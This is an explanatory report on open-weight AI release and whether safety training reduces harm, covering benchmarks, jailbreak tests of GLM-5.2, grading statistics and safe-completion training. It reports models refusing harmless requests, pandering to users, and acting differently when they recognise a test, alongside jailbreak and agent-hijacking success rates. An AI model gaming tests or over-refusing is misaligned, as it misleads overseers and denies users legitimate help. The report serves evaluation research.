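# Open release of AI models and the evidence that safety training does more good than harm

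## What are the two claims, and what would count as evidence for them?

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone may download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Developers of both kinds commonly give their models safety training, which is meant to make them give fewer harmful answers or take fewer harmful actions.

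Whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models is now publicly disputed, and a lot of money is at stake. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives an example. In September 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models.

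Disputes about open release involve two claims. The first is that open release adds to the risk of serious harm. The second is that safety training improves a model's outputs on balance, because the harm it prevents exceeds the value lost when the model refuses legitimate requests or waters down its answers to them. People often argue about the first claim and take the second for granted. But a standard objection to publishing weights is that anyone can then undo the safety training, which is a loss only if the training was doing some good.

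Both claims are comparisons. The first compares a world where the weights are public with one where they are not, but where other models, search engines and textbooks still exist. The difference in risk between the two is the release's marginal risk. The second compares a model with the same model without its safety training. The words "on balance" matter because the same answer can help one person and help another do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of a user who asks about key weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. That user could be a public health student or an attacker.

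### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, though journalists and companies often call them that. In software, open source means that people can get the code and may use and modify it with few restrictions. A model has more parts than a program: the weights, the code that runs it, the code that trained it and the training data. The Open Source Initiative, a body that approves open-source licences, says in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that an AI system is open source only if its makers release all the necessary code, data and parameters on approved legal terms. It applies a similar rule to weights on their own, which must come with the code used to produce them and information about the data used.

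Meta released the weights of its first Llama model, and the code for running it, in February 2023. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* recounts that the licence ruled out commercial reuse and that the Open Source Initiative did not accept the model as open source. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but adds that this alone does not make them open source AI.

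Openness therefore comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues set out seven, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, data and code are public without restriction. The most important step for the risk claim is making the weights downloadable, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Data and training code matter more for the benefits, since other researchers need them to reproduce the work.

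### How developers make a model and train it to be safe

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a text, adjusting its weights whenever its guess is off. Bengio and colleagues write that this involves billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained in how to behave. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, because either could plausibly come next in a document.

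Next, in instruction training, developers show the model many examples of requests paired with good responses and adjust the weights so that it produces similar responses. A model that has had this training but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests is called a helpful-only model. Companies rarely offer one to the public, but it is useful as a comparison.

Safety training then works in roughly three ways, which developers usually combine and often mix with further training in helpfulness.

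The simplest method of safety training teaches the model to imitate good responses to harmful or delicate requests. People write or select these responses, which may be a refusal, a partial answer, or a pointer to help.

In the second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a human rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate scoring model, then adjust the main model towards answers that score well. In the standard formula, if the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. An AI model can also do the rating, which is far cheaper. In either case, the model learns what raters approve of, which is not always what is good. Bengio and colleagues report that human ratings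 carry error and bias, and that models trained on them sometimes pander to the user.

The third method uses written principles. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmfulness. People can inspect the principles, but someone still has to choose them.

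All of this changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets these changes too. The download does not include system-level safeguards, which are protections around a model such as input and output filters, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. Whoever hosts the model controls these safeguards. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A company that hosts an open-weight model can build similar filters, but it cannot impose them on a person who runs the same model at home.

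Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after a model's weights are released. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. But it is slightly too strong by the framework's own account. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the base model's training data, and that mitigation still applies after release.

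### The chain from training to harm

Safety training can reduce harm only through several steps. Training changes what the model outputs, some people use those outputs, and some of those uses hurt somebody. A crude formula makes the steps visible:

harm = N × c × a × d

N is the number of harmful requests that people make, and c, the compliance rate, is the share of those requests that the model fulfils. a is the share of fulfilled requests that someone acts on, and d is the average damage when they do. Safety training acts directly on c. If it cuts c from 40% to 20% and the other three stay the same, harm falls by half.

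Other things probably do change. A person who meets a refusal may rephrase the request or use another tool, in which case some of the harm still happens. The requests that the model now refuses may come mostly from curious people who would never have acted on the answers, while determined people still get them. Harm could also fall by much more than half if training blocks the few most dangerous answers and lets trivial ones pass. Some refusals deny a nurse or a security engineer something useful, and the size of that loss likewise depends on what they would have done with the answer and how easily they can find it elsewhere.

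Most measurements concern c. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result was a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the dividing lines. Yu and colleagues object that researchers treat refusal rates as real-world outcomes, although halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

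Similar refusal rates can lead to different numbers of harmful answers, because some requests are more common than others. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each type that got through by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful content. These estimates don't cover what anyone did with the answers. People who download a model specifically to avoid a host's monitoring may also ask for quite different things than users of a hosted chatbot.

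The review covered only benchmarks, so it cannot show that nobody studies the later steps, but broader assessments also suggest that few people do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that the dozens of governance instruments now in use rarely measure real-world effectiveness. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that evidence on technical safeguards is limited partly because developers replace models before anyone can collect systematic data on how well the safeguards worked under realistic conditions.

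### Which evidence should count for more

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence about AI safety into seven categories, including expert judgement and mathematical proof. Most of the support for the two claims comes from four kinds of evidence that are more concrete than these categories. The four kinds differ in how far along the chain they reach and whether they include a comparison.

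Benchmark scores are the weakest evidence. A person or another model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the score describes one model's outputs on one set of prompts. A good score does not show that safety training produced it, since a weak model may give a harmless answer only because it does not know the harmful one. Scores also do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores, however, barely differed from those of the more reliable versions.

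Rare harms add a statistical problem, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out exactly. Suppose that a tester wants to tell a model that gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts from a model with half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer at all, the odds that this is the worse model get multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

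When p is 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts halve those odds and 458 cut them tenfold. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, is big enough for either. When p is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on all 520 multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly evidence. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good figures for the base rates. Testers can also gain much more from a procedure that sharply separates safe models from unsafe ones than from a longer list of prompts. Still, the first claim is about serious harm, and a clean benchmark result is least informative when the harm is rare.

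Comparing the same model with and without safety training gives better evidence, and the second claim needs at least that much. The comparison shows what the training changed, including any rise in refusals of legitimate requests. A base model is a poor baseline because it also lacks instruction training, so it will handle even harmless requests badly. A helpful-only version is a better baseline, but for closed models usually only the developer has one. Even a well-controlled comparison measures only the model's outputs.

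Randomised trials measure how an AI model affects what people can do. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model, so that a difference in how the groups perform reflects the model and not the kind of person who chooses to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these trials from benchmarks, which involve no randomised participants, and from observational studies, which it holds cannot support causal claims. The trials usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. Such a trial provides evidence about the first claim. To test the second, researchers would have to randomise people between a safety-trained model and a helpful-only one.

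Researchers can't ethically let trial participants cause a disaster, so they measure a substitute, such as performance on a harmless task that requires similar skills. Some drug trials similarly track a blood marker instead of deaths. Kaur makes this comparison and says that, as in medicine, a substitute is good evidence only if it predicts the real outcome in the relevant population. For biological or cyber attacks, that population is small and hard to recruit.

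Records such as police cases, incident databases and companies' reports of abuse are the only direct evidence of real harm. This makes them the most relevant evidence, and a well-documented pattern of harm should outweigh any number of test scores. They are much weaker evidence of cause, because a record that a criminal used a model does not show that the crime would have failed without it, and prevented crimes leave no record. The records are also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find good documentation that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The gap is worst for open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, developers cannot observe how people use a downloaded model or trace misuse back to its source. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight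 model than for a closed one whose host keeps logs.

### How the two claims depend on each other

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without safety training would fulfil 80% of dangerous requests, that training reduces this to 5%, and that others can restore the 80% after release. Publishing the weights then gives up the protection that training provided, and the loss is greater the better the training worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards in released models as relatively easy to remove, so this scenario is plausible. Safety training that works but can be undone after release is therefore an argument for keeping weights closed.

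If the training only brings the rate down to 75%, or if the answers it blocks would not have harmed anyone, then removing it changes little and that argument is much weaker. If the training does more harm than good by making models refuse legitimate work, then being able to remove it is a benefit of open release. There would still be a case for closed weights, because a host can filter, monitor and ban users, and those safeguards may be worth having whether or not the safety training is.

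The two claims also concern different people. The first is largely about a few capable people with bad intentions, and anyone who uses the altered copies they share. The second is about all users, most of whom will never modify a model and will get the developer's safety training whether or not they download the weights. Training could improve millions of ordinary conversations while barely slowing down the few with bad intentions. It could also annoy nearly everyone and still stop one serious attack, which an average over ordinary requests would not show.

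## How are harmful outputs measured?

Testers measure harmful outputs by giving a model a set of harmful requests, grading its answers and calculating the compliance rate, the share of requests it fulfilled. How they choose the requests, run the model and grade the answers can change this rate substantially, so two careful teams can publish very different figures for the same model.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

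Some requests are easy to classify as harmful, because the user states a criminal purpose and almost nobody would want a model to help. Others are harder, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on its model Fable 5, gives the example of defenders who use a model to scan their own code. A tester can remove the ambiguity by writing a malicious purpose into every request. But real attackers have no reason to state theirs, so a model that scores well on such a test may still help them.

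Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. A company's hosted version usually comes with standing instructions and filters, while a downloaded copy has only what its user adds. A model's word choice is partly random, so the same request can get a refusal on the first try and an answer on the second. Some testers ask once and others ask many times. Many also try jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a safety-trained model to answer when it would otherwise refuse.

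Human graders are slow and expensive, so large tests mostly use models, which receive the request, the answer and a scoring guide. Some early tests instead used a program that searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted the answer as harmful if it found none. This method misses harmful answers that follow an apology and wrongly counts nonsense as harmful when it contains no apology.

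Partial answers also complicate measurement. Suppose a model fully answers 4 of 30 requests, partly answers 5 and refuses 21. Its compliance rate is 13% if only full answers count and 30% if partial ones count too. Either rule is defensible, but readers cannot interpret the rate without knowing which one the tester used.

### What the tests of 2023 and 2024 added

By early 2024 researchers were publishing one jailbreak after another, often with very high success rates. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many of these successes were empty, because the model had stopped refusing but had not produced anything useful. They assembled 313 harmful requests and built a grader that judges three things: whether the model refused, and, on scales from 1 to 5, how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

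(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that gets 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, while a pass/fail test might record it as a complete failure of the safeguards. Souly and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on a model that answered harmful requests anyway. With hardly any refusals to overcome, the jailbreaks could do little except change the quality of the answers, and many of them made it worse.

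Another weakness of compliance rates is that a model can get a perfect 0% by refusing everything. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest to catch this. It has 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program, and 200 similar-looking questions that really are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2, run with the standing instructions Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions.

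OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, applied the same idea on a much larger scale, with about 80,000 harmless requests that models had written to look harmful. Models that refused more toxic requests usually refused more harmless ones too, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.88. A few models did better than the trend, so this doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Some of the "harmless" requests are also debatable, because models did most of the labelling. Still, a low rate of compliance with harmful requests is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate for the same model.

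All three tests consist of single questions. Companies now also sell models as agents, which use software tools over many steps. A list of questions can't show whether or when an agent would stop, so testers in 2026 also use long tasks, attacks tailored to one model, and replays of real conversations.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the GLM-5.3 model that Anthropic criticised, with both single questions and long tasks. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026. The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

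For the cyber questions, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests and kept them private. Every request had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much other security work could be legitimate. CAISI ran the requests first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. Grader models judged the answers, and CAISI counted only those marked "fully compliant". GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with and without a jailbreak.

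CAISI then gave the model 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The score was the average number of messages the agent got through before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a maximum of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. The score measures willingness rather than skill, because a model can work through all 300 messages without building a working attack.

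CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Z.ai's training seems to have taught the model to react more to stated intent than to the work itself, and stated intent is the easiest thing for an attacker to leave out. Defenders also build exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix, and they would get no help from a model that refused all such work, so the right number of refusals was not necessarily 10. CAISI reports no over-refusal test for GLM-5.2 or the models it was compared with.

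On a separate private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

For both subjects, CAISI also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained. It listed keywords for each question and calculated the percentage that appeared in the answer. It did this because, as Souly and colleagues explained in 2024, a jailbreak may get a model to respond without getting anything useful from it. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so compliance rates alone would have made the jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were. Keywords are still a rough guide, because an answer can contain all the right terms and be wrong. CAISI notes that its biology test does not assess accuracy.

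CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, with filters and other system-level safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding filters. A malicious user would meet these same conditions, so the comparison is fair for judging the risk of open release. It is less useful for judging safety training, because filters may partly explain the American models' low compliance rates. CAISI also did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the safety training removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they cover only what a user can achieve by rewording requests.

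Anthropic's tests of the successor model, GLM-5.3, show the same asymmetry. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want other groups to replicate the result. Anthropic and CAISI used different tests, so comparing their figures does not show that Z.ai's safeguards got worse between versions.

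### Why SaferAI found no refusals at all

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and its result seems to contradict CAISI's. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

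The choice of requests probably explains most of the difference. SaferAI compared how well models perform cyber and biology tasks, and such tasks usually ask for work without giving a criminal reason for it. They are more like CAISI's 10 exploit tasks than its 30 malicious questions, and CAISI saw no refusals on the exploit tasks either. The two sets of cyber results are therefore compatible.

The biology results are less clear. CAISI's figures imply that GLM-5.2 declined at least some sensitive questions, while SaferAI counted no refusals. Dual-use questions have legitimate uses by definition, so a model might well answer all of them and still refuse some of the sensitive questions CAISI picked. CAISI has not published its questions, so nobody can compare the two sets to check this.

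| Test | Requests | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cyber questions | 30 single messages with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI, exploit tasks | 10 multi-step tasks with no openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| CAISI, biology questions | A private set of sensitive questions | Answered more than American models, less than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Never refused |

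SaferAI's trouble with Claude also shows how refusals interfere with tests of ability. A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. CAISI dealt with this by testing the abilities of the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

### Grading errors, small samples and repeated attempts

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading percentage. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that 5% of a model's answers are in fact harmful. The share that the grader flags is

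0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

so the measured rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true one. Harmless answers are so much more common that they make up just over half of everything flagged. A tester who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives back 0.05.

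The same errors can make safety training look less effective than it is. If training cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 20% to 5%, a 75% reduction, the rate measured with this grader falls from 22% to 9.25%, a 58% reduction. Even for a model that never gave a harmful answer, the measured rate would be about 5%.

To use the correction, testers need the grader's error rates, which they usually get by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The rates also have to hold for the model being tested. A grader that scores one model's blunt refusals accurately may be less accurate with a model that adds several paragraphs of general advice to its refusals. CAISI gives no error rates for its graders, so outsiders can't correct its figures.

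Small samples cause a different kind of error. If a model fulfils none of 30 harmful requests, its true compliance rate may still be nearly 10%. The highest rate p that fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level solves

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of requests.) A tester would need 299 requests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%. The same calculation applies to CAISI's 10 exploit tasks. If the model refuses none of 10, it might still refuse up to 26% of similar tasks. In either case, the calculation assumes that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. Ten tasks from one benchmark are not a random sample of all cyberattacks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

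Picking the best of many jailbreaks, by contrast, inflates the measured success rate. If a tester tries each of 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests, and each jailbreak has a true success rate of 10%, the highest score will be about 22% on average by luck, assuming the results are independent. CAISI avoided this in a separate test of whether outsiders could hijack an agent by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. CAISI describes no such split for the 30 cyber questions.

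Compliance rates also usually describe a single attempt, while a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

or 63%. Independence matters a great deal here. The same 1% average could arise because the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99. Someone who repeats one of those 99 requests will then get nowhere, however long they persist. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, and testers can find out where by repeating each request many times and reporting how the successes are spread. Repeated attempts matter more for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy has no host to notice a hundred similar requests.

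### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

Once a benchmark is public, copies of its questions spread across the web, and developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. A model can then learn to refuse those exact questions while still answering reworded versions. CAISI's private cyber and biology questions are much less exposed to this problem, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the tests.

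Public jailbreaks can leak into training in the same way, and CAISI's hijacking test gives an idea of how much that might matter. Hijacking attacks hide instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, so its perfect score against public attacks overstated its robustness. The 30 jailbreaks in the cyber test were also public, and CAISI reports no tailored ones for that test.

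Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Open-weight models seem to be developing it too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, at 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), which covers the same research, reports that Chinese models had been near zero a few months earlier.

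These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Some also count only what a model writes. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that its alignment was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less often.

Researchers disagree more about how noticing a test affects a model's scores than about whether models notice tests. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and inducing it reduced that behaviour. This effect would make test results look too good. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found something similar in a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut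 Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Performance moved in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. A model that misreads the purpose of a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

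None of these studies measured compliance with simple harmful requests, and it isn't obvious whether awareness of being tested would raise or lower it. A model that takes a request for a test might refuse in order to score well, or might answer because doing so seems to have no real consequences. One way around the problem is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each fixed, and simulates how a new model would behave from there. This also makes the mix of requests more realistic, but it requires records of real use, which a developer doesn't have for people who run downloaded copies.

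### Safety scores that track general ability

A test can be free of all these errors and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. For each of many models, it combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

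Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A developer could raise such a score by training a larger model and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The correlation was negative on a test of hazardous knowledge, where more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

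Two years later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* that it remains unclear whether advances in ability bring matching improvements in safety, and they partly blame fragmented testing. Ability may also now affect safety scores in a new way, through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) observe that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

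Refusal rates seem less vulnerable to this criticism than the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found most suspect. GLM-5.2 scored within two percentage points of Claude Opus 4.8 on CAISI's graduate-level science questions, yet it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Ability can't explain a gap like that, though filters might explain some of it. Scores that include the quality of an answer are more vulnerable. If a developer makes a model more knowledgeable without changing its refusals, its harmful answers will become more detailed, and a combined score like StrongREJECT's will get worse. Reporting compliance and detail separately, as CAISI did, makes it easier to tell whether a model is complying more often or only giving more detailed answers.

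## Does safety training reduce harmful outputs?

Safety training reduces harmful outputs on developers' tests, often by a large margin. There is less evidence that it does so in real use, and the evidence about unfamiliar situations is mixed. Most of the controlled comparisons come from companies that sell the models. The recent ones usually compare a new kind of safety training with an older kind and rarely include a model with none, so they show which kind works better but not how much either reduces harmful outputs.

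### The first comparisons

Early evidence from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared it with its base model, GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's, because the training had mainly taught it to follow instructions.

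Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported a more useful comparison the same year. Bai and colleagues hired people to chat with models and choose between pairs of answers. In some conversations the workers picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer, which the training then discouraged. Models trained only on the helpfulness choices were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on both. Since both kinds had learned to follow instructions, this is good evidence that the safety data worked, at least against the sort of provocation the workers had used in the training conversations. Anthropic published the choices, so outsiders can repeat the training on other models.

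### Penalising answers by severity

Developers went on to train models to refuse harmful requests outright, but whether these models refuse can depend on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) twice asked o3, an OpenAI model with this kind of training, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 later pointed to the same weakness.

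OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning follows. Two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is the product:

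reward = h × s

An answer that severely violates OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of s = 0 and earns no reward, however useful it is. Minor violations get a score between 0 and 1. To use invented scores, a flat refusal with s = 1 and helpfulness h = 0.1 earns 0.1, while a safe answer that covers only general principles might get h = 0.6 and earn 0.6. The formula lets the model trade a little safety for helpfulness, since a complete answer with a minor violation, at h = 1 and s = 0.7, would earn 0.7, more than the fully safe answer.

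To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The two versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, all on sensitive subjects and more than half about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a grader model checked the answers against OpenAI's policy.

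In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the model trained to refuse. GPT-5 Thinking did better than o3 by 9 percentage points on the unclear prompts and 10 on the malicious ones, but only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training.

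Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably minor. Their reward formula and severity results both make that plausible. Under the formula, a useful answer can still earn a reward despite a small violation. To measure severity, another grader, which was not given OpenAI's policy, rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. Fewer of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high.

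The severity difference was very large in a separate test of o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so its rate of such answers per prompt must have been lower by at least

1 − 14.7 / 42.7 = 0.66

or 66%. A pass/fail score would have missed most of this. The controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, though, so differences between o3 and GPT-5 other than the safety training may explain part of the gap.

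OpenAI also had people judge answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusing model's, and they put a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers in the worst category. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe and 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 Thinking had half as many answers in the worst category. They also found the safe-completion answers more helpful. In the controlled pair, they chose the safe-completion model's answers 53% of the time and the refusing model's 30% of the time. Because the reviewers used their own judgement, these results do not depend on OpenAI's definition of harm or on a grader model's errors.

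This is good evidence that one kind of safety training beats another on realistic requests. However, none of the answers went to users, and the test did not include a helpful-only version, so it cannot show how much harm either kind of training prevents. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the prompts are private conversations and the controlled pair of models exists only inside OpenAI. Another developer could fairly easily try the reward formula on its own models.

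### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

OpenAI has also published estimates from real use. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. OpenAI wanted the model to notice signs of crisis, avoid agreeing with delusions, and direct people to human help, and the training had little to do with refusing requests.

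The table below shows results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The first two columns of figures compare the updated GPT-5 with the previous version. In those columns, a "bad" response is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's written guides. The last column compares the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, using clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations.

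| Subject | Estimated fall in bad responses, real use | Bad responses on hard tests, before and after | Fall in bad responses, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 73% and 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% and 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% and 3% | 42% |

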